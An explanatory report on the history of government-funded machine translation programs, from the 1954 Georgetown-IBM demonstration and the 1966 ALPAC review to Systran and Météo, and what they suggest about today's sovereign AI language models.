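# Lessons from national language technology programs for sovereign AI models

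## What national language technology programs and sovereign AI models are

A national language technology program is a government-funded effort to make computers translate, transcribe speech, read text aloud, check spelling or answer questions in human language. Governments have paid for such work since the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union took up machine translation. In the 1980s, Japan funded the Fifth Generation project, a plan for a new kind of computer, and the European Community funded a translation system called Eurotra. In the 2020s, many governments have turned to large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce text. The newest projects are often called "sovereign AI".

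Two computer scientists connected sovereign AI models with older national programs when they gave evidence on AI to a House of Commons committee in February 2023. Wendy Hall said that Britain had to develop "a sovereign large language model capability". Nigel Shadbolt recalled the Alvey programme, which Britain funded in the 1980s because everyone was "terribly worried" that Japan's planned parallel computers would put its manufacturing far ahead. The two fears look alike, but how far the outcome of the older programs applies to the newer ones is harder to settle. That depends on what governments wanted, how the machines worked and what counts as success.

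### Why governments pay

Iceland's program of 2019 to 2023, which aimed to keep Icelandic usable in digital life, is a clear example of a national language technology program. A consortium of universities, institutions and private companies took on five projects. *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2019–2023* (2020) lists them as language resources (dictionaries, collections of recordings and bodies of text that developers can build from), speech recognition, speech synthesis, machine translation, and spelling and grammar checking. The program had €14 million, according to European Language Equality's *National AI Strategies* (2022). That survey found dedicated programs in only four European countries: Denmark, Estonia, Iceland and Spain. Another eighteen had limited funding for language technology, and Austria and Serbia had none.

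Iceland's motive is to keep its language alive. Fewer than 400,000 people speak it, so a commercial developer has little to gain from serving them. Small countries' spending for this purpose varies widely. *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, by the journalist Kayser-Bril (2026), reports that the Slovak government has given its national text collection about €30,000 a year since 2002, while Estonia now spends close to €1 million a year on language resources and Lithuania almost €10 million.

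Governments that work in several languages also have an administrative reason to fund language technology, which is the ongoing cost of translation. The European Union, for example, publishes its laws in all 24 of its official languages.

Intelligence and defence aims are harder to document. In December 2022 the AI Council, a group of outside experts advising the British government, drafted a memo, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity*, which warned that hostile states could use language models to spread disinformation, write attack code or identify undercover agents. Chavez (2024) observes in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* that very few governments mention security aims in public statements about the AI they build, but suspects that these governments have such aims anyway.

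Governments tend to pursue industrial policy and prestige together in these programs. In 2022 Spain committed €1 billion over five years to promoting its languages. Kayser-Bril writes that the plan explicitly aimed to dominate AI services in Latin America, and suggests that the money for Basque, Galician, Valencian and Catalan may also help Madrid upstage independence-minded regional governments. In January 2026 the head of Serbia's e-government services presented a planned national model as an instrument of "state sovereignty". A model may also give a government some standing abroad. Chavez argues that countries that used to attend talks on international AI rules as observers or customers can take part as developers if they have their own models.

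### Three ways to translate one sentence

To translate the English sentence "The bank is closed" into Spanish, a computer has to choose between several possible words. "Bank" may mean a place for money (*banco*) or the side of a river (*orilla*). "Is" may be *es* or *está*. "Closed" has to agree with its noun, so it is *cerrado* after the masculine *banco* and *cerrada* after the feminine *orilla*.

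In a rule-based system, people write the dictionary and the grammar by hand. The program looks up each word, finds the options above, and works out the structure of the sentence: a noun phrase, a form of "to be", and an adjective that describes a state. One rule assigns *está* to states of this kind. Another chooses *banco* unless a word such as "river" or "flood" appears nearby. A last rule makes the article and the adjective masculine, which produces *El banco está cerrado*. A linguist can inspect each step and fix any that are wrong. But the number of rules becomes a problem, because exceptions need their own rules, rules start to interfere with one another, and much of the work has to be redone for each new language pair.

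A statistical system replaces the linguist's rules with counts. Its developers collect texts that exist in both languages, such as treaties or parliamentary records, and line them up sentence by sentence. From these a program estimates how often "bank" corresponds to *banco* and how often to *orilla*. From Spanish text alone it estimates how likely any run of Spanish words is. In the classic design, the system takes an English sentence E and searches for the Spanish sentence S that gives the highest value of

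P(S) × P(E | S)

Here P(S) is the probability of S as a piece of Spanish, and P(E | S) is the probability of E as its English counterpart. By Bayes' theorem, the product of the two ranks the candidates in the same order as P(S | E), the probability of the translation given the original. Suppose P(E | S) is 0.2 for both *El banco es cerrado* and *El banco está cerrado*, since either verb regularly matches "is". If the wording with *está* is fifty times as common in Spanish text, its product is fifty times as high, so the system chooses it without anyone having written a rule about the two verbs. The method's weakness is that its counts are unreliable where little bilingual text exists, which is normal for small languages.

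A large language model receives the sentence inside a request, such as an instruction to translate it into Spanish. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The network passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. In each layer the list for "bank" changes according to the words around it, so an earlier remark about a flood shifts it towards the riverside meaning. The final layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. If *El* scores highest, the software adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, which yields *banco*, then *está*, then *cerrado*. (Real systems often pick at random among the likeliest tokens, and a token may be only part of a word.)

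The same model can summarise a contract or answer a question, because both tasks amount to continuing a text. But no single line in the model corresponds to the rule for *está*, so a developer who finds an error cannot correct it the way a linguist corrects a dictionary entry.

A government's choice of method determines what it has to buy. Rule-based translation takes years of linguists' work, statistical translation needs bilingual text, and a large language model needs enormous amounts of text and the computers to process it.

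### Parameters, compute and weights

A large language model's parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers inside it. Training from scratch starts with random values. A training program runs a stretch of text through the model, compares the predicted next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this until it has worked through the training data. The first models in SEA-LION, Singapore's government-funded family of models for Southeast Asian languages, had between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters and were trained on 980 billion tokens, according to Chavez.

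Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, written in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token. For 7 billion parameters and 980 billion tokens, that gives

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (9.8 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4 × 10²² FLOP

Doubling both the size of the model and the amount of text quadruples the figure, which is why costs climb so steeply.

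The content of the training text matters as well as the amount. In 2023 Taiwan's national academy released a trial model that, when users asked about National Day, answered 1 October, the national day of the People's Republic of China, instead of Taiwan's 10 October. The developers blamed unexpected uses and hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods. Chavez thinks training data from China probably made the problem worse.

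SEA-LION also illustrates the main choice open to a national developer, whether to train a model from scratch or adapt an existing one. The Singaporean team trained the first version from scratch. For the second, it took Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from the American company Meta, and trained it further on text and instruction-following in Southeast Asian languages. Llama 3 was the base model, and the further training is called fine-tuning in the broad sense. Some specialists reserve that term for the later, supervised stage and call further training on raw text "continued pretraining". Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, and the new model keeps many of the base model's strengths and weaknesses.

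Singapore could do this because Meta had published Llama 3's weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, within the terms of its licence. The developer may still keep the training data secret. With a closed model, customers send their requests to the supplier's computers, and the supplier can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it.

### Where the phrase "sovereign AI" came from

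Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train large models, made the phrase famous but did not coin it. In July 2021 the German start-up Aleph Alpha announced that it had raised €23 million to build "Europe's largest, sovereign AI language models". The release is available on the site of UVC Partners, an investor, as *Aleph Alpha secures €23 Million Series A funding* (2021). In December 2022 the AI Council's memo called for "national and sovereign capability" in large language models, and Hall gave evidence to Parliament on 22 February 2023.

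In *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency*, Jang (2025) collected all 485 articles in a large news database that contained the words "sovereign AI" by April 2025. The earliest appeared on the website WalesOnline on the day of the hearing, which suggests that it reported on the hearing, though Jang does not make the link. A news database misses company releases and draft memos, so Jang's date shows only when the phrase first appeared in the press.

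Nvidia's campaign began in November 2023, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris audience that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, 2026). He repeated the message in Dubai in February 2024, and *Sovereign remedies* (Ray, 2025) credits that speech with bringing the term into general use. By May, Nvidia was describing sovereign AI to investors as a multibillion-dollar business (DFRLab, *The sovereignty trap*, 2024). Meinhardt and colleagues cite reports that it now brings in roughly $30 billion, about 14% of the company's revenue. Nvidia therefore had an obvious commercial interest in persuading countries to build their own AI, but the British and German examples show that the worry about dependence was real before its campaign began.

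### Why no agreed definition exists

In Nvidia's blog post *What Is Sovereign AI?*, Lee defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own "infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". In October 2023, a coalition within the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum had already proposed a broader definition, which Ray quotes, centred on a country's capacity to "understand, muster and develop AI systems" while keeping control over them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, needed a definition it could use for counting, so its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) requires material government support, an explicit national purpose and a substantial project in computing, models or data.

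A project can meet one of these definitions but not the other. If a ministry pays a local university to fine-tune Llama on American chips, the project meets the think tank's definition but not Nvidia's, at least if "own infrastructure" is meant literally.

Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) attributes the vagueness of "AI sovereignty" partly to disagreements over earlier terms. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that China's 2010 doctrine of "cyber sovereignty" meant state control over the internet within its borders, whereas European politicians used "digital sovereignty" to mean choice and agency for society as a whole. The Stanford paper also identifies other causes. Governments use "sovereignty" to mean national autonomy, while companies use it to mean control over their own data and software. The term can also refer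 to control over chips or control over a model, which are different things. Finally, governments have different goals, some of which conflict. For example, strict rules that keep data in the country may strengthen a regulator but hold back local research.

Governments differ widely in what they mean by AI sovereignty. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) points out that the European Union applies the term to restrictions on foreign cloud providers, while Malaysia applies it to hosting American and Chinese data centers side by side. According to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* (consensusdrift), a White House official told other governments that they could have sovereign AI right away by adopting American technology. It is convenient for politicians that the term can mean either avoiding American suppliers or buying from them, which may be one reason it has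 no settled definition.

In this report, a sovereign model is a language model that a government backs or that fits a government's AI policy, and that is meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers or to serve national languages. The definition does not require any particular degree of independence.

### Four yardsticks

Governments fund these programs for several reasons at once, so a single verdict of success or failure leaves out too much. Four questions give a better assessment, and a program can succeed on some and fail on others.

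The fair test of a program's technical success is whether it met the goal its sponsors set at the start, before they knew what would turn out to be easy. Some goals, such as a target for translation quality, are simple to check, but "sovereignty" is hard to check unless someone has specified sovereignty over what and against whom.

One measure of a language technology program is whether people use what it produces. A translation system can reach its target and still go unused, for instance if correcting its output, known as post-editing, takes a human translator longer than translating from scratch. A crude system can still have regular readers if their alternative is no translation at all. The best evidence that a system is useful is repeated use by people who could have chosen something else. Downloads are weak evidence because they take almost no effort.

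A national language technology program can be judged by what it leaves behind. Trained people, dictionaries, text collections and testing methods can outlast the software the government paid for, and may contribute years later to another country's product. This standard is generous and easy to abuse, because nearly every research project trains somebody. A program deserves credit for a legacy when someone can name the later work that drew on it.

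One way to judge a public language technology program is to consider whether the money would have done more elsewhere. The ALPAC report of 1966 did a version of this for American machine translation by comparing it with the cost of human translators. Tanner and colleagues raise the same issue for sovereign AI, warning of "duplicative or stranded public investment". No one can observe the alternative, so evaluators have to consider what others paid for a similar result, what the government could have bought ready-made, and whether anyone else would have served the language at all. A program's cost can also be hard to establish. The investment totals in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which tracks 184 projects, combine announced plans and signed contracts with money that governments have already spent, so a headline budget may be a poor guide to what a program cost.

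## American and Soviet machine translation, 1954 to 1966

American interest in machine translation grew out of a worry that hardly anyone in the United States could read Soviet science. Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* (2017) cites a 1948 study in which Russian accounted for a third of all scientific papers published in languages other than English. In 1947 only 17 American high schools taught Russian. Computers had helped break wartime codes, and in a 1949 memorandum Warren Weaver, the natural sciences director of the Rockefeller Foundation, suggested treating a Russian article as a text "really written in English" but put into code. He expected scientific papers to be easier to translate than other writing because their meaning is less ambiguous.

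Human translators were meanwhile translating much of the backlog. The company Consultants Bureau made a profit on translated Soviet journals, partly by paying translators $4 per thousand words when the usual rate was $12. In 1955 the American Institute of Physics began publishing a Soviet physics journal in English with a government grant. Machine translation competed with human translation from the start, but its sponsors took about ten years to compare the two properly.

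### The demonstration of January 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials, led the project with IBM. The linguist Paul Garvin devised the rules and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, counts 61 different sentences, most of them about chemistry ("Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes"). The system had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries.

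Each dictionary entry was a Russian word, stem or ending with at most two English equivalents and up to three numerical codes. The first code determined which rule the program applied. The program checked the other two when applying any rules triggered by neighbouring words.

One of the sentences contained the word *ugla*, which the program split into the stem *ugl-* and the ending *-a*. The stem had two equivalents, "coal" and "angle", and the code 121, which called up the second rule. Under that rule, the program checked the next entry and chose the first equivalent if the entry carried the code 221, or the second if it carried 222. The ending *-a* carried 222, so the program chose "angle". Another code on the ending called up a rule that supplied the word "of" and put it in front, giving "of angle". If the text had *uglya* instead, the different ending led to "coal". The method was linguistically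 sound, because the Russian words for "angle" and "coal" take different endings in the genitive case.

Other entries worked only because Garvin knew which sentences were coming. The machine translated the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" or "constitutes", depending on a code attached to the word before it. Garvin gave the name Vladimir the code for "appears", and the machine printed "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". But Russian speakers also use this verb to say that someone *is* a director. With the same code on the name, the machine would have printed "appears" in that sentence too. To fix this, someone would have had to add a third equivalent and a test for choosing it, then check that the sentences that already worked still did.

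Each rule in the Georgetown program could look only at neighbouring entries and choose between two equivalents, and the program stored no information about which words were nouns, verbs or adjectives. The sentences it translated contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. A Russian case ending produced either one fixed English preposition or nothing. Hutchins accepts that the program could have handled more chemistry sentences if they kept to the same patterns, but he sees no way of extending the entries behind the more general sentences. Once they had proper funding, the Georgetown researchers studied the coding scheme again for a few months and then abandoned it.

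The promises went well beyond what the demonstration had shown. Dostert forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might be translating in important fields of several languages, and said that 100 rules would be enough to govern 20,000 words. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a special translating machine within three to five years. But Dostert also called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the Wright brothers' first flights, so he did not pretend to have a finished product. IBM mentioned in its press release that the program needed two and a half times as many instructions as a simulation of a guided missile's flight, but few reporters repeated this.

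### Money and competition

After the demonstration, Georgetown received no government funding until June 1956, according to Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. Soviet interest seemed at the time to have prompted the grant of $100,000, of which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) supplied $65,000 through the National Science Foundation (NSF). The CIA later gave Georgetown about $1.3 million directly. Dostert had four teams compete using different methods, and other groups started work at universities and companies around the country.

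The New York demonstration helped create Soviet interest in machine translation. Dimitrij Panov, who directed the Soviet Institute of Scientific Information, visited IBM in early 1954 and apparently saw the system run. That October he wrote a survey of the field's prospects, which prompted the KGB to support research at a computing institute in Moscow. Panov's colleagues ran their first trials in late 1955 on the BESM, a new Soviet computer, and had a prototype in 1956. It translated English into Russian using a vocabulary of 952 English words and 1,073 Russian ones.

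The Soviet program worked through a series of yes-or-no questions. To translate "much", it first checked whether the word before it was "how". If so, it printed the Russian for "how much". If not, it checked for "as", and so on through a dozen numbered steps. Some later steps checked whether the next word was a noun, which Garvin's rules had no way to do. The Moscow team had put grammatical information into the dictionary, kept the dictionary separate from the program, and separated the analysis of the English sentence from the construction of the Russian one. These were better foundations, and Hutchins writes that they made it easy to extend the system to new subjects. But the system was still rule-based, and the team had to foresee each choice.

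*The forgetting and rediscovery of Soviet machine translation* (Gordin, 2020) describes the two countries as explicit competitors, with the Soviet Union soon prominent for the scale of its work and the variety of its methods. Historians usually date the Soviet boom from roughly 1955 to 1965. The American report that so damaged the field came out in November 1966, so it can hardly have started the Soviet decline, whose causes are harder to establish. Some Soviet work continued, and Olga Kulagina, a leading researcher of the 1950s, was still active in the field decades later.

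### The committee and its question

In October 1963 the director of the NSF, acting also for the other American sponsors, the Department of Defense and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to review machine translation and advise them on it. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, met from April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Hutchins (1996) points out in *ALPAC* that two of its members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it.

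ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) recognises two possible grounds for funding such research: intellectual interest in a field relevant to the agency's mission, and a clear promise of early savings, better performance or help with an operational need. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly been funding it on the second ground, and judged machine translation on that basis alone.

This practical standard was a reasonable reading of what the sponsors had wanted, and it was fair to Dostert, given what he had told the newspapers. But it meant that a system of no use to a government reader in 1965 counted as a failure, whatever others might later build from it. The committee called the work's effect on linguistics "by far the most important outcome", but took this as a reason to fund linguistics.

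The committee then asked whether the government was short of translation, and found that it had more than enough. The Joint Publications Research Service, a federal translation office, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Some 500 translators were registered for work in Washington. The committee also asked government information offices whether a lack of translators had held them back. Nine clearly said yes, but seven of those blamed a lack of authorised posts, a budget problem that computers could not solve. The committee noted that scientists could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less, and it worried that agencies were translating too much, including articles that nobody would read.

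### How good the translations were

John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, ran an experiment to measure translation quality. He took six English translations, three human and three machine, of passages from a Russian book about machines and thought, and picked 144 sentences at random. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates with no Russian and eighteen people who could read scientific Russian rated them. No one saw more than one version of the same sentence.

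The raters first scored each translated sentence for intelligibility on a scale from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (perfectly clear). Then they read the original, or a careful English translation of it, and scored how much new information it gave them. A high score meant the translation being tested had lost much of the original's meaning. The raters also timed themselves with stopwatches.

The undergraduates gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. On Carroll's scale, 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. The six translations ranked in nearly the same order on lost meaning and reading time. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones, but the averages were far apart.

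In practice, the Air Force edited machine translations before giving them to readers. Its Foreign Technology Division in Ohio ran a machine translation service with a staff of 43, many of them post-editors. The computer translated about 7,500 Russian words an hour, but the average document took 109 days to come back, and even a high-priority one took 44. Most of that time was spent on post-editing, preparing the final copy and waiting between steps. The Joint Publications Research Service, without a computer, promised 50 pages in 15 days.

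The Research Service was also cheaper, at the equivalent of $21.60 per thousand Russian words against $36 for the Air Force's post-edited output. The committee thought the Research Service's translations were better too, but the evidence for this was weaker. Seven editors ranked five translations from each office and placed the Research Service's higher overall, but the difference was not statistically significant in the committee's own test.

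The post-editing experiment in the 1966 ALPAC report had more mixed results than the report's main text suggests. Twenty-three translators each translated one Russian passage and post-edited a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks. The four fastest translators would have lost 34% of their output by switching to post-editing, while the four slowest would have gained 37%. Eight people found post-editing harder and eight found it easier. Hutchins objects that the committee nevertheless quoted at length from a translator who disliked it. The figures suggest that machine output could have helped some government translators, though not the fastest.

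### How many readers made the machine too expensive

Raw machine output, without any post-editing, was much cheaper to produce than a human translation, but it took longer to read. In Appendix 9 the committee worked out when the readers' lost time would cancel the saving. Its formula was

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

where S is the saving per thousand words, C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly cost, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours it takes to read a thousand words of each.

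For human translation the committee used the Research Service's $21.60, and for raw machine output $7.63, so the machine started with an advantage of $13.97. A reader cost $10 an hour. Following Carroll's experiment, the committee assumed that machine output took twice as long to read, or 0.16 hours per thousand words instead of 0.08. Each reader therefore used up

10 × (0.16 − 0.08) = $0.80

of the saving, which ran out at 13.97 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 17.5 readers. With 17 readers the machine was still slightly cheaper, and with 18 it was not. Hutchins rounds the threshold to 20. One agency routinely made 175 copies of about 90% of its translations, so for most documents the machine seemed hopelessly uneconomic.

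The answer depends heavily on the reading time, for which the committee had another estimate. In a 1965 study for the Air Force, cited in the report's main text, the American Institutes for Research found that people read raw machine output only 21% more slowly than human translation. With that figure, each reader costs about 17 cents, and the threshold rises to about 83 readers. The table gives both versions, calculated from the formula because some of the savings printed in the report contain arithmetic errors.

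| Number of readers | Saving per 1,000 words if reading takes twice as long | Saving per 1,000 words if reading takes 21% longer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13.17 | $13.80 |
| 10 | $5.97 | $12.29 |
| 18 | −$0.43 | $10.95 |
| 80 | −$50.03 | $0.53 |
| 175 | −$126.03 | −$15.43 |

Besides reading more slowly, readers of raw output in the same study scored 25% to 29% lower on comprehension, which the formula leaves out. On the other hand, the committee assumed that each of the 175 copies had a reader who finished it, which is odd because the committee complains elsewhere in the report about translations nobody reads. If only one recipient in ten read the whole text, raw output would have about broken even, even on the committee's own reading times. The calculation shows that machine translation was a poor choice for widely read documents. The committee conceded that it was cheaper for a document that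 one analyst wanted to skim, but doubted that there were enough of these to justify a computer centre.

### Twenty million dollars, or twelve

The report's best-known figure is the "some $20 million" the government had spent on machine translation and related subjects over ten years. The appendix lists $19.8 million, of which $11.9 million came from the armed forces, $6.6 million from the NSF and $1.3 million from the CIA.

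Hutchins thinks American machine translation research received closer to $12 million or $13 million. ALPAC's higher total includes about $1.6 million for other items: $59,000 for ALPAC itself, about $35,000 for conferences, about $101,000 for a group in Cambridge, England, and almost $1.4 million for work at the University of Pennsylvania that people even then did not regard as directly related to machine translation. The larger doubt concerns the Air Force's $9.6 million, for which the appendix lists no recipients. Hutchins cites evidence that up to two-thirds of this may have gone on developing computer equipment. Subtracting both the $1.6 million and the full two-thirds leaves a little under $12 million. His range is therefore plausible, but it depends mostly on the two-thirds estimate. Either sum was a lot of money for what the sponsors got, and Hutchins agrees that the return was poor.

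His objection to the report's scope is stronger. The committee considered one language pair, Russian into English, and one customer, the American government. That was a natural place to start, since three government agencies had commissioned the study. But a surplus of Russian translators in Washington is little evidence of whether machine translation would be useful to a company that sells machinery in eight countries, or to a government that has to publish in several languages. The committee also looked at the European Coal and Steel Community, which worked in four official languages, and praised the computer glossaries that its translators used. It did not ask whether such an institution might one day have more use for machine translation than the Air Force had. Readers outside the field nevertheless took the report as a verdict on machine translation everywhere.

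Hutchins also criticises how the committee presented the state of the art. It printed samples from four recent systems, all translating an article on space biology. The translations were poor. One had "the maritime piglets" for guinea pigs and left many Russian words untranslated. The committee then invited readers to compare the samples with sentences from the 1954 demonstration, which were clearer. But Garvin had built the 1954 system around its sentences, while the four later systems, two of them experimental prototypes, were translating general scientific text that nobody had prepared for them. The comparison therefore cannot show that the field had gone backwards, though it does show how badly the 1954 demonstration had misled people about the difficulty of the task.

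Hutchins still accepts that the translation quality was "undoubtedly poor" and did not seem to justify the spending. He also thinks the committee was right to call for computer aids for translators and more basic research on language.

A 2008 blog post, *can be aptly compared with challenges*, criticizes the committee for backing the wrong kind of basic research. Pierce and his colleagues expected progress to come from detailed linguistic theories, which the post finds surprising because statistical ideas from communication theory should have come naturally to them. Statistical translation eventually grew out of those ideas. The committee did not ignore them completely, since its recommendations include "statistics" in a list of topics for linguists, and Pierce warned that work with miniature models of language had been deceptive. But it treated the computer mainly as a tool for testing grammars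 and proposed no work on statistical translation.

### What the report ended

Pierce had tried to protect computational linguistics (the use of computers to study and process language), which he valued. Reviewers at the Academy feared that the report, read by itself, would lead the government to stop funding this research along with machine translation. Pierce therefore wrote a statement asking for $2.5 million to $3 million a year, enough for four or five centres at $600,000 to $700,000 each, and named the NSF as the natural source. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's science policy committee, passed the request on in July 1966 without any commitment, adding that his committee had not weighed it against the NSF's other programs.

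It is unclear whether the NSF ever funded a program of that size. Winfred Lehmann, who led the machine translation project at the University of Texas, recalls in *Machine Translation Resurrected* that funding was "abruptly cut off", that some support continued, and that the NSF paid no further attention to machine translation until 1985. According to *future of computational linguistics* (2021), the field's professional society dropped "Machine Translation" from its title in 1968 and became the Association for Computational Linguistics.

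Several American projects had ended before the ALPAC report, though people often credit the report with closing them. According to Hutchins, work at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962 and at Harvard in 1964, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. Air Force spending had also fallen well before the committee met, from $1.5 million in 1959 to about $600,000 in 1963, though it rose to $2 million in 1964 before falling again. Other projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and in Lehmann's group in Texas until 1975.

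Hutchins blames the report for the loss of substantial American government funding for about twenty years, and for a reputation for failure that made an interest in machine translation almost shameful. He does not name any project that stopped because of the report, so the damage fell mainly on work that was never started. Some developers continued despite it. One of the four samples that the committee printed as evidence of poor quality probably came from Autotran, a forerunner of the commercial system Systran.

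## Translation systems and shared tests that outlasted the 1966 cuts

Systran, a rule-based system that the US Air Force adopted soon after the ALPAC report, traces back to the Georgetown project through Peter Toma, a Hungarian émigré who joined Georgetown in 1958 to turn its linguists' rules into a working program. In *My First 30 Years with MT* (1997), Toma recalls spending every weekend from November 1958 to June 1959 on a Pentagon computer that the project could use for free. He left in 1961 and wrote two new systems, Autotran and Technotran, with logic that he describes as totally different from Georgetown's, so Systran drew more on his experience at Georgetown than on the project's code.

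Toma's next sponsor was the German Science Foundation, which in 1965 asked ten linguists and ten computer specialists to assess his plans, then gave him a grant. The Air Force's Rome Air Development Center also funded him. He dates Systran's installation at the Foreign Technology Division in Ohio to January 1969, while Hutchins, in *Machine Translation over Fifty Years*, gives 1970. The earlier date may refer to a first version.

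### What the Air Force did with rough translations

ALPAC had documented long delays at the Foreign Technology Division. By the mid-1980s the division was using Systran to translate 50,000 to 60,000 pages of Russian a year, and its editors corrected only about a fifth of each text. Bostad, who worked at the division, explains in *Machine Translation in the USAF* (1986) how it chose which parts to correct.

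After Systran translated a document, a second program put a line of marks in front of likely errors. It flagged words missing from the dictionary, short acronyms, and about forty words that Systran often got wrong. It also flagged places where two readings had seemed about equally likely. An editor scrolled to each flag, corrected the words around it if necessary, and left the rest of the text alone. A skilled editor could edit 15 to 20 pages an hour.

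The readers were engineers, physicists and other specialists who already knew their subjects and wanted to know what Soviet researchers were doing. Staff screened documents before translating them, but sometimes only 10% to 15% of a document was relevant. Readers could send back an important passage for heavier editing, which happened with about 1% of translations. Bostad reported that users liked the service. He helped to run it, so his report should be treated with some caution, but the 1% figure suggests that the rough version was usually good enough. The division had found a steady supply of documents that only a few people wanted to skim, which ALPAC had thought too rare to justify a computer centre.

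Systran improved through thousands of small corrections. As in the 1954 program, each one could spoil sentences that the system had previously translated well. *Quality Control Procedures in Modification of the Air Force Russian-English MT System* (Bostad, 1982) describes the safeguard, a program that showed how a change altered the English output.

### The European Commission finds its users

The European Commission signed its first contract with Toma's company at the end of 1975, for an English–French system. The Commission assigned six translators to the project for two months, and five then went back to ordinary translation. The sixth, Ian Pigott, stayed for about 17 years. In *Systran Development at the EC Commission 1976 to 1992*, Pigott (1993) writes with obvious affection for the system but is frank about its failures.

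The Commission insisted on getting the program's source code, which let its staff and contractors correct the analysis of sentences as well as add words to the dictionary. They worked from real documents, which contained much that grammar books left out. For example, the program treated a colon as a pause within a sentence, like a comma. When the team found that colons in the Commission's texts usually ended a sentence, they changed the default, and the translations improved considerably.

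From 1976 to 1985 the Commission paid Toma's company $590,000 under nine contracts, mostly for new language pairs. This low figure excludes payments to local contractors, who numbered 35 by the early 1990s. Results varied widely between languages. Some French-to-Italian output was almost as good as human translation, but after ten years of work translation into German was still "far from satisfactory".

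For years the Commission assumed that Systran's users would be translators. Its policy was to bring every document up to a high standard, and translators often found that correcting Systran's output took longer than dictating their own translation. Around 1980 one translator, Emma Wagner, proposed rapid post-editing, which meant correcting the grammar but not the style, at up to four pages an hour. Readers were content, but the translators who had pioneered the method gave it up in 1989 because it saved them little time.

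A nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe was meanwhile translating French papers by machine, without human translators. Few of its scientists could read French, and human translation was too slow and expensive for papers they only wanted to scan. From 1980 to 1985 the centre tracked Systran's progress on two sample texts of about 150 sentences each, which it kept secret from the developers. The number of errors fell from over 300 to about 45, and the share of comprehensible sentences rose from 75% to 95%. This is better evidence than most tests of the period, because the developers could not have tuned the system to those sentences.

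The Commission had spent more than a decade offering Systran mainly to staff who had less use for it. It then offered raw output to all its staff. Monthly use grew from about 400 pages in 1988 to 1,800 in 1991 and more than 10,000 in September 1992, when 88% of requests came from departments other than the translation service. Officials used the output to skim foreign-language documents and to draft in their own language, and they sometimes used it unedited in meetings with national experts. The last increase followed a publicity brochure, and Pigott guessed that only about half the use came from people with something concrete to gain. Even on that estimate, Systran passed the test of repeated voluntary use.

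### Why weather bulletins were easy

Canada had a permanent need for translation because its federal government publishes in English and French. The TAUM group at the University of Montreal began working on machine translation around 1970, and from 1973 the government's Translation Bureau funded the work in the hope of practical results. The first was Météo, which translated English weather forecasts into French and went into daily use in 1977.

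Météo's first version had a dictionary of about 1,200 entries and another 300 for idioms and place names. Forecasters wrote in short, telegraphic sentences with no relative clauses or passives, so the program could work through a forecast in a few passes. It first picked out numbers as dates, hours or temperatures, then phrases of time and place, and finally the weather itself. Because the dictionary sorted weather conditions into types, the program could translate "heavy" rain as *forte pluie* but "heavy" fog as *brouillard généralisé* (widespread fog). A 1,200-word dictionary would not be much help with general English, where "heavy" can also describe furniture, traffic or a heart.

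Météo also rejected any sentence that it could not analyse completely and sent it to a human translator's screen. The usual causes were misspellings, unknown words and odd constructions. Isabelle and Bourbeau (1985), in *TAUM-AVIATION*, put the rejection rate at about 20% and the volume at 8.5 million words a year. They describe Météo as the only system of its time whose output was good enough to use without revision.

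John Chandioux, who had led the Météo team at the university, later developed the system commercially. In 1996 his company made a version for the Atlanta Olympics. It could not simply reuse the Canadian system, because American forecasters wrote differently. Chandioux and Grimaila (1996) report in *"Specialized" Machine Translation* that the new version translated 306,000 words of forecasts and warnings during the Games, 93.2% of them near perfectly. These are the vendor's own figures, and bilingual meteorologists checked the output.

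### The same team and aircraft manuals

In 1976, before Météo was fully in service, TAUM began work on translating aircraft maintenance manuals. Its staff grew from seven to a peak of 20 in 1979, when the group demonstrated a prototype for the manuals on hydraulic systems. The system's dictionary eventually contained 4,054 English entries, more than three times as many as the first Météo had, but the main difficulty was how the words combined.

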